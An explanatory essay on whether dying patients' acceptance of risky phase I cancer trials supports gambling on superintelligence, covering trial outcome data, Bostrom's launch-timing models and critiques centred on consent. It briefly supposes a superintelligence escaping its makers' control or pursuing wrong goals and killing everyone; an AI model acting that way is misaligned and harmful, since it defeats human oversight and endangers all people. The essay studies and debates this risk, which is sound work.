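# Dying patients' acceptance of experimental treatment as an analogy for gambling on AGI

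## What dying patients are offered, and what the comparison claims

Many people with fatal illnesses agree to experimental treatment that will probably not help them and may harm them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think humanity is in a similar position. Without new medicine, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades. Very capable AI might bring that medicine, or it might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he likens developing such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

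Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most work as well as people can. Superintelligence, the step after AGI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. An extinction gamble is a choice that offers large benefits but might kill everyone, such as launching a superintelligence that might escape its makers' control.

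How much the comparison can support depends partly on what dying patients actually accept. For cancer, the records on that are good.

### Who joins a phase I trial, and what it costs them

A phase I trial is an early study of a drug in people. Its main purpose is to find a tolerable dose, not to treat the participants. Researchers usually raise the dose from one small group to the next. If the drug advances, phase II trials test for signs that it works. Phase III trials then compare it with existing treatment, and the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), often relies on their results when deciding whether to approve the drug.

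Phase I cancer trials mostly enrol people with few other treatment options. Naoko Takebe, an oncologist at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), says in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, an interview with Sharon Reynolds, that patients must usually have exhausted the standard treatments, or be unable to take them, before they can join.

The trials also exclude the sickest patients. Goel, Negassa and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers*, list the usual criteria as a life expectancy of more than three months, normal organ function, and enough strength for most daily activities. They followed 738 patients who entered 64 phase I trials at a cancer centre in the Bronx between 1999 and 2016. The typical patient had already had three treatments. Median survival from the first dose ranged from about 8 to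 12 months, depending on when patients enrolled.

Clinic visits take up a good part of the time these patients have left. *Time Burdens for Participants With Advanced Cancer in Phase I Trials* (2024) covers the visit schedules of 71 trials with 3,904 participants. The median participant stayed in the trial for two and a half months. Screening and the first month took seven days of visits, and over the whole trial participants spent 15% of their days at planned appointments, for infusions, heart tracings, physical examinations and usually a biopsy. That figure leaves out unplanned visits. *Time Toxicity Experienced by Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trial Participants* (Durbin, Lundquist and colleagues, 2024) counted every inpatient and outpatient day for 408 people in early-phase trials and found a share of 22.5%. Some of those days would have gone to medical care even without the trial, since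 these people are very ill.

Side effects are common and often serious. Goel and colleagues found that about 20% of the Bronx patients had severe or life-threatening effects on the blood, and about 28% had such effects on other parts of the body.

### The odds

The largest body of evidence comes from NCI-sponsored trials. In *Early drug development in solid tumours*, Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022) reviewed the individual records of 13,847 patients in 465 phase I trials between January 2000 and May 2019. The trials tested 261 drugs, alone or in combination, against solid tumours, which are cancers that form a mass, such as lung or breast cancer.

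Treatment-related deaths were rare. There were 93 (0.7% of patients), counting every death that the investigators judged possibly, probably or definitely caused by the treatment under test, and the rate did not change over the two decades. In all, 1,111 patients (8.0%) died while on a trial, mostly from the cancer where the records give a cause.

The response rate, the share of participants whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear, nearly doubled from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19. The ASCO Post's *Trends in Grade 5 Toxicity and Response Rates in Phase I Trials* summarises the same research group's parallel analysis of 3,308 patients with blood cancers. Those patients responded far more often, but they also died of the treatment more often (60 deaths, or 1.81%).

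| Period | Solid tumours: response | Solid tumours: tumour gone | Solid tumours: treatment-related death | Blood cancers: response | Blood cancers: complete response | Blood cancers: treatment-related death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 18.5% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| 2006–12 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| 2013–19 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 50.6% | 26.0% | 2.1% |
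| Whole period | 12.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 14.7% | 1.8% |

In the NCI's figures, the response rate was 4.2% in trials from 1974 to 1982 and 10.6% in trials from 1991 to 2002. Both older analyses included blood cancers, which respond more readily than solid tumours, so the 9.6% rate for solid tumours alone in 2000–05 does not mean that results had got worse. Takebe attributes the later rise to targeted drugs, immunotherapies and new combinations.

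A given patient's chance of responding may differ from 18% for two reasons. The NCI database held a response assessment for only 9,325 of the 13,847 patients, and if none of the others responded, the rate for the whole period falls from 12.2% to 8.2%. Response rates also vary greatly by type of cancer. In the most recent years, Chihara and colleagues found rates above 25% for lung cancer, bladder cancer and melanoma, but 4.7% for colon cancer and 1.4% for pancreatic cancer.

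The design of the trial matters about as much. Combinations of drugs produced responses in 15.8% of patients, and single drugs in 3.5%. About 70% of the NCI's trials tested combinations, and many of these included a drug that the FDA had already approved, which may account for some of the responses. Most people who hear "experimental treatment" picture a trial that gives a new drug to people for the first time, but drug companies run most of those trials, and the NCI data include few of them. *First-in-human phase I study to evaluate safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, immunogenicity* describes one such trial, which tested PF-07209960 in 37 patients with advanced solid tumours. Two of the 29 patients whose tumours doctors could assess responded, and 17 of the 37 died during the study.

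Response rates have not risen in every recent study. The Bronx patients, whose results appeared in 2024, had a response rate of 6.5% and a treatment-related death rate of 0.9%, though many of them enrolled in the early 2000s. Children's trials do seem to have improved. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 studies published between 2004 and 2015 and found a response rate of 10.3%, with fatal drug-related events in 2.1% of the children. The later *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* reports a response rate of 25.2% across 242 courses of treatment. The usual figure of about 1% of participants dying from the treatment therefore fits adults with solid tumours, but 2% is closer for blood cancers and for the earlier trials in children.

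### What a response is worth

Under the usual criteria for solid tumours, a partial response means that the tumours measured on a scan have shrunk by at least 30% in diameter. In advanced cancer, they generally grow back. Of the two patients who responded to PF-07209960, one had a response that lasted nine and a half months and the other had one that lasted three. Response rates also predict survival poorly, as shown by several pooled analyses cited in *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments* (Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, 2025).

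Their group at McGill University prefers a different measure, which is how many participants receive a treatment that the FDA later approves for their disease. AusDoc's *Slim chance participants in phase 1 cancer trials will benefit* reports that in a sample of 1,000 phase I cancer trials, 1.2% of participants received a treatment that was later approved for their condition at the dose they were given.

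Ouimet and colleagues then applied the method to phase II. They randomly sampled 400 trials that began between late 2012 and late 2015, with 25,002 participants and 332 drugs, and allowed seven and a half years for approval. They found that 16.2% of participants had received a treatment that the FDA later approved, with a margin of error from about 10% to 23%. Only 9.3% had received one that also had a substantial clinical benefit on the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale. The increase from 1.2% in phase I to 16.2% in phase II suggests that phase I trials keep most useless or dangerous drugs away from later patients.

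Many patients don't benefit even from an approved drug. In The ASCO Post's *Participation in Early Trials May Provide Some Patients With Access*, Charlotte Ouimet says that between a tenth and a half of patients benefit meaningfully from many cancer drugs. Ouimet and colleagues combine this range with the phase II figure to estimate that roughly 20 to 60 people must enter a phase II trial for one of them to benefit from an effective drug. The same calculation with the phase I figure gives roughly 200 to 800 people.

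In the NCI's solid-tumour trials, about twelve patients had a tumour response for every one who died of the treatment. By the approval yardstick, however, a phase I participant is somewhat less likely to gain from a drug of proven worth than to die of the treatment. That yardstick is probably too strict. A patient whose tumour shrinks on a drug that later fails in larger trials may still have gained some months, and a patient who received a good drug at a dose below the approved one is counted as having received nothing of value. But tumour response is too generous a yardstick, because it counts a smaller tumour as a benefit whether or not the patient lived longer or felt better.

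Experts are divided in the same way. Takebe thinks phase I trials have more potential to help participants than doctors commonly believe, and wants more referrals. Jonathan Kimmelman, the bioethicist who leads the McGill work, told Healio in *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) that the scientific value of a phase I trial, not the prospect of a cure, justifies its risks. Kimmelman also thinks many patients pay little attention to averages and hope to win the lottery by joining a trial that gives them the next imatinib, a leukaemia drug that can add decades to a life.

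On either reading, patients in a phase I trial mostly accept a heavy burden in time and side effects, and a risk of death from the treatment near 1%, for a small chance of benefit. This is some way from the popular picture of a desperate patient who stakes everything on a cure. So the typical phase I trial does not give the comparison with AI an example of dying people who knowingly take a large risk of being killed by the treatment. Bostrom's heart patient, who faces a high risk of dying in surgery but could gain many good years, is a better example.

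### Two claims in one comparison

Writers who compare humanity to a dying patient may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the other.

The descriptive claim is a prediction that mortal people with a say over AGI will take large risks, as people near death do. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people are terrified of death and want AGI and superintelligence as soon as possible because they feel they have "nothing to lose". If so, longevity research would remove some of the reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a related conclusion through theory. In its model, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher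 risk. This result predicts behavior only if the people in charge of AI are selfish in this sense and reason well about the gamble.

Some people do not fit the descriptive claim. In Aporia's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, a writer who has had a stroke opposes AI progress while believing that it may offer the only way back to health. One case cannot show how most people behave, but it does show that someone can have a strong personal reason to want AI progress and still oppose it. The phase I record also supports the descriptive claim less than it appears to, because the figures include only patients who volunteered and leave out those who declined. Takebe says that enrolment has tended to be very slow, partly because some doctors are unenthusiastic about referring patients, so slow enrolment does not show that patients are cautious either.

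The normative claim is that a dying patient who accepts a risky treatment may be choosing well, and that if so, humanity could choose well by accepting a gamble that risks extinction. Bostrom defends this claim, which doesn't depend on anyone behaving as the descriptive claim predicts. Someone could also accept the descriptive claim and reject the normative one, expecting frightened, ageing leaders to rush towards AGI and thinking it a disaster that they will.

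Bostrom's version of the analogy takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter worries that readers will forget this restriction and treat the surgery metaphor as a general argument for speed. A defender of the paper concedes in reply that the person-affecting stance is not an all-things-considered view, and calls it one possible component of a more complex one.

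Opponents reject the normative claim. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that calls it madness to say humanity must gamble on superintelligence even while accepting that it would likely kill everyone. Its main reason is that there are other ways to solve the world's problems. By this argument, humanity is like a patient who does not qualify for a phase I trial because they have not run out of standard treatments.

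Kimmelman's account of phase I trials raises a further difficulty for the normative claim. If the risk is justified because the trial produces knowledge for later patients, a participant's choice may be reasonable as a way to help them even when it is a poor bet for the participant. Researchers still learn which compound or dose to abandon when a phase I drug fails. If a gamble on AGI causes extinction, no one is left to benefit from what was learned. A defence of that gamble therefore has to rest on the expected benefit to the people who take the risk, and the phase I evidence is weakest on that kind of benefit.

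## The case for seeing humanity as a patient facing surgery

Bostrom defends the gamble by comparing how many years people now alive can expect to live with superintelligence and without it. He concludes that they can expect more years with it, even if the launch is very dangerous.

### Why surgery and not Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as several writers have, because a person can stay safe by declining to play roulette, while humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Everyone also lives with some risk of a global catastrophe unrelated to AI, and he expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

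He prefers to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value later years compared with earlier ones, and how much better they would feel afterwards. It also depends on whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. In the AI case, waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to delaying the launch so researchers can make the system safer.

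Bostrom takes the person-affecting view partly to keep the problem manageable. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. Leaving out future generations has a large effect on the answer. In a 2003 paper, he showed that if very long delays make extinction less likely, they can be best for someone who gives future generations full weight.

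In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Bostrom also said he was irked by opponents who complain that AI developers will kill them and their children. That complaint concerns people who already exist, so he asks what would be best for those people. Levy objected that extinction also means nobody else is ever born. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned about that, but the paper looks at a different question.

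The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* describes the view more sympathetically, as an unwillingness to sacrifice people who are definitely dying now for people who might never exist. It also acknowledges that the answer depends enormously on how much one cares about those possible people.

Readers of the paper argued over whether ordinary people hold such a view. One defender pointed to falling birth rates, and to politics that is almost entirely about the living, as signs that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. A critic replied that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Both may be right, because people can care much less about future generations than about the living and still care about them somewhat, whereas Bostrom's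 models give future generations no weight.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. He gets this figure by rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth, which is about 73, and the median age, which is a little over 30.

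To estimate life expectancy after a successful launch, Bostrom starts from the mortality hazard, or yearly risk of dying, of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07%. If that hazard stayed constant for life, average life expectancy would be one divided by it, or about 1,400 years. He considers this estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

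Let x be the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

Forty is a little under 3% of 1,400, so the inequality holds as long as x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for any hazard and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the mortality hazard without superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Without a launch, a person can expect q₀/m₀ in quality-adjusted years. With one, they can expect (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. The second amount is larger if

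x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

The formula gives these thresholds when people would otherwise have 40 years left:

| Quality of life after success | Threshold if people then live 1,400 years | Threshold if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop, the threshold drops to 33% unless life also becomes much better (right-hand column). So the 97% figure depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, which is a much larger benefit than any phase I cancer trial offers.

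A superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100% under his assumptions. But the model has no outcome worse than death. One critic suggested that whoever controls the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Any real possibility of that would lower the tolerable chance.

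### When to launch

A heart patient can often postpone surgery, and in Bostrom's second model the launch can be postponed too. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the catastrophe probability, now written p, falls at a constant continuous rate k. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.051.

His launch rule states how far p should fall before launch. To derive it, consider a short delay of d years and what it does to a person's expected years of life:

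- The person lives through the delay itself, which adds about d years.
- The catastrophe probability falls by k · p · d. Survivors of the launch can expect 1/m₁ years, so this adds k · p · d/m₁ years.
- The person may die of something else first, with probability m₀ · d. That would cost them the (1 − p)/m₁ years they could have expected from an immediate launch.

Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains exceed the loss. After dividing by d, the condition is

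1 + k · p/m₁ > m₀ · (1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives p · (m₀ + k) > m₀ − m₁. It is therefore best to launch once

p ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If safety never improves, k is zero and the rule gives 97% again. The next table uses Bostrom's hazard values of 1/40 before launch and 1/1400 after it.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
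|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, another year of waiting makes the launch barely safer, while each person runs a 2.5% risk of dying of something else. When progress is very fast, a year or two removes nearly all the risk, so waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest at rates in between, when each year reduces the risk enough to justify waiting but the work takes many years. But if the risk starts above 97% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

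If the risk from launching AGI starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting almost nine years, until the risk is 32%, gives the highest life expectancy, about 774 years, though about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait. Waiting 60 years would reduce the risk to about 2%, but only 22% of today's people would still be alive for the launch, and life expectancy would fall to about 336 years.

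The length of life after success matters much less here than in the first model. Even if success made people immortal, the threshold in this example would rise only from 32% to 33%. But if success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 11% and the best wait would be about 30 years.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant hazard of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of just over eight billion. About 62 million people actually die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the population, because most people are still far from old age. With a hazard of 0.75% and safety progress of 5% a year, the launch rule gives a threshold of about 12% instead of 32%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right threshold is between these two figures, and the best wait in the example is longer than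 nine years.

The decision to count only existing people matters even more. Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and causes other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. Individual deaths no longer count, so the hazard in the rule is 0.1%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this planner should wait until the catastrophe probability falls to about 1%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's figures.

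One reader of the paper proposed a compromise in which the living give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, this would extend the wait from about nine years to 22 and cut the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%. So even a modest concern for future people could halve the risk worth taking.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

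Bostrom then adds three features of the patient's choice to the model. The table shows their effect on the same example, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after success is also twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
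| Extra years also have diminishing value | about 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours a later launch because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while a failed launch would take away years that are near. Better quality of life favours an earlier launch, since people then lose more by waiting. But with 5% safety progress and 3% discounting, the threshold never goes above 52%, however good life becomes, because a better life also makes it more important that the launch succeeds. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting also favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

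Bostrom motivates the last change by pointing out that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Flipping doesn't change their expected years of life, so people who refuse must value the extra years less than the ones they already have. He models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x years is proportional to x raised to the power 1 − γ, and a higher γ means more caution. He sets γ to 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life.

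That value implies only mild caution. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life. In the launch-now-or-never model, this γ lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%. The studies behind this estimate concern ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people would value a thousand extra years. Bostrom himself cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which the best length of time to run a dangerous AI depends heavily on how quickly extra benefits lose value. In Jones's model, too, people can tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates.

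### Reach AGI quickly, then pause

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that a launch is possible at any time. Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between its arrival and its full deployment. Safety researchers can work only on weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their research. He expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly as the easier problems run out.

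In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year just after AGI arrives, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%. Under the basic launch rule, waiting is worthwhile at the 70% rate unless the risk is already below about 2%. That threshold rises to 8% at the 25% rate and 32% at the 5% rate. Pauses are short because the risk falls as the threshold rises, and the two usually meet within months or a few years.

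This is also why Bostrom favors reaching AGI quickly. About as many people die during a year of waiting before AGI as during a year of waiting after it, but waiting makes the launch much safer if it happens just after AGI arrives. In one of his cases, AGI would arrive in five years by default, and the best plan speeds up development so that the launch comes after only 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks a long pause at that stage could be dangerous, because systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war.

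The advice depends on safety research speeding up once AGI exists and on a pause taking place, and either may not happen. If the research does not speed up, much of the reason to hurry disappears. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also notes that the lead is currently a few months. A developer that hurried to AGI and then found it could not risk stopping would have given up the slower, safer years and got nothing in return.

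He is wary of government-imposed pauses. A national moratorium with an exemption for security could move AI work into the military, and an international ban could become permanent. Calling for a pause too early could also make people less willing to support one later. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

He treats two further complications separately. Test results could guide when to launch, and the old and the sick have reason to want a launch sooner than the young do.

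### The 97% objection

One reader objected that the paper would in effect permit a 97% risk of extinction. The objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Under the simple model, this has the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first deal monstrous, but the second is arguably worse, because the first leaves survivors who could have children and carry on human culture. The reader concluded that anyone who rejects the first deal should also reject the second.

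Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch increases life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out much that matters, including how benefits and harms are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He built the later models partly because of these omissions. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same.

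Bostrom's reply addresses the 97% figure but not the whole objection. As the reader pointed out, the same comparison applies to whatever risk remains when launch becomes optimal under a later model. In the example above that risk is about 32%, so the corresponding deal is the certain death of nearly a third of humanity. Bostrom's wording also invited the misreading. He headed the two tables of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting". His reply is a better guide to what the mathematics supports, since a patient who learns that an operation would raise their life expectancy still has to decide whether to have it.

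### Decker's version

Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Decker starts from the premise that everyone is going to die anyway and that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent it. On this view, extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were already coming. Decker supports some safety work but would accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI.

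Much of the essay tries to show that other moral views do not rule the gamble out. For a utilitarian, Decker argues, everything depends on the numbers, such as how likely extinction is and how good life with AGI would be. People who think morality is a matter of duties might object that developers have no right to put others in danger. Decker replies that everyone endangers others when they drive to work or pass on the flu, so imposing a risk cannot by itself settle the question. An objector who answers that the risk from AI is too large is also arguing about numbers.

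That reply overlooks that someone can believe in a right not to be put in danger and still allow very small risks that nearly everyone imposes and benefits from. The risk from driving fits that description far better than a substantial risk of killing everyone does.

Decker's argument for ignoring future people is more original. Decker treats morality as something like a bargain among people who each pursue their own wellbeing, and believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. People who would be born in a world without AGI would refuse, but Decker doubts that it makes sense to ask them. Even a slight change to the moment of conception produces a different person, so there is no fixed group of future people to bargain with. The offer would have to go to everyone who could exist, and Decker thinks it is more responsible to consider the preferences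 of people who already exist.

The essay's weak point is its view of death. Decker holds that death harms only the living, because the dead experience nothing. If so, it is hard to see why escaping death would be worth a large risk. Decker could answer that living people's preference to go on living counts, but that preference also counts against dying early. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 40 years each on average, which is much more than a rearrangement. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that if only the living matter, then changing when they die is "a really big deal". Bostrom's models avoid this problem because they count the years that a failed launch would take away.

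Decker also offers no evidence that everyone would accept the trade. People would surely want to know the odds, and Bostrom's coin-flip example suggests that many would refuse if the odds were poor. Those who refused would face the same risk as everyone else.

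## The case against: a patient chooses for himself

A heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches a dangerous superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused. This objection stands even if all of Bostrom's numbers are right. A surgeon who knows that an operation would lengthen a patient's life has a reason to offer it, but may not perform it on a competent adult who says no.

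The objection reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives". His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### What consent requires in medicine

Before an operation or a trial, doctors must tell the patient what they plan to do, the risks and likely benefits, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The patient must understand this and be free to refuse. People who join a trial can also withdraw at any time. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles that shaped the US rules for research on people, names information, comprehension and voluntariness as the three elements of consent.

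A launch of superintelligence could meet few of these conditions. Developers could disclose that there is a risk, but nobody knows how large it is. People who objected would face the same danger as people who agreed. Nobody could withdraw after a launch went wrong, whereas a phase I participant who feels ill after the first dose can stop treatment.

Medicine allows some treatment without the patient's consent. Doctors treat unconscious people in an emergency, and parents decide for young children. Whoever decides should follow the patient's known wishes, or the patient's interests if those wishes are unknown. The emergency exception is for patients who cannot be asked. A defender of the surgery comparison could say that humanity is like an unconscious patient, since eight billion people cannot each be consulted, but pollsters regularly ask people about AI.

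### The taxi and the opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

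Häggström points out three differences between the two cases. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes are also far higher in the AI case, with great possible benefits on one side and eight billion lives on the other. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be putting at risk. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

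The difference in stakes is less clear than he suggests, because Bostrom's case depends on the benefit being worth much more than five minutes. If jumping the bridge would give each passenger another thousand years of healthy life, some would accept a 1% risk. The point about permission still holds, because one passenger's agreement doesn't give the driver permission from the others.

Häggström's precedent is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but recommended further work, and the test went ahead anyway. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for an acceptable risk at three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the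 time, that is about 7,000 expected deaths among people who had no say in the limit.

Some people would accept far more risk from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts above 10%. He also warns against allowing each new model the same amount of risk.

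Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgement. Patients with different attitudes to risk can choose different treatments, but launching AGI exposes everyone to the same risk, which will almost certainly be more than some people would accept.

### Hansson's dilemma

Häggström takes the next step of his argument from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving everyone affected by a project a veto would stop almost every large project, because someone will always object. Häggström thinks such a rule would have halted the technological progress that made the world rich. But without a veto, some people face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

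This dilemma rarely arises in medicine because one patient's refusal does not stop another from having the operation. Häggström suggests that a closer case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect virtually everyone. He concludes in the 2025 paper that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw no sign of either condition.

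By the US midterm elections of November 2026, superintelligent AI had at least become a campaign issue. A few days before the vote, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Häggström made his demand for consent more specific in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom's paper. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he says might be "a bit much", but he thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. He adds that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he considers shockingly elitist. He summarizes his own earlier paper a little loosely, saying it insisted on informed consent, when it had argued that the medical version of informed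 consent fits badly.

### Would a majority be enough?

A majority vote does not resolve Hansson's dilemma. If 60% of the world voted for a launch, more than three billion people would still face the risk against their will. Democracies often overrule minorities, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision, and sometimes they can move away or receive compensation. Extinction would rule out all of these remedies. A launch approved by vote would be more legitimate than one decided by a single company, but it would still lack the kind of consent a patient gives a surgeon.

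The condition is also one-sided, because it requires consent for a launch but not for a delay. People die while humanity waits, and some of them would have preferred to take the chance. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, two commenters argued over whether a delay harms these people. One said that a cancer patient can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The other replied that a government that forbids the research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The reply works well against a ban on ordinary medicine but less well against a ban on AGI research, because stopping the surgeon would be much easier to justify if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital.

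A world vote would also have practical problems. No institution can hold one, about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and many adults live in countries without free elections. Agreement among governments would be easier to get, but a government can agree to something that most of its citizens oppose.

Voters would also need to understand the question, and their answers may depend on who explains it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event lasting about an hour, where Soares gave a short talk, discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The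 mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book about extinction, so it does not represent the public. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023, their median answer was only 5%. Someone who believes the risk is 5% and someone who believes it is 70% would be voting on very different gambles.

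Häggström's condition is still useful as a minimum, because a developer who cannot persuade most people to accept a risk has a weak claim to be acting for them. Specialists seem to agree that developers should not set risk thresholds alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) covers 166 experts and a public consultation, whose participants generally thought that several groups should set them.

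### Nobody has asked the sick

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. They describe anyone who would risk every adult and child for a small chance of personal immortality as a cartoon villain.

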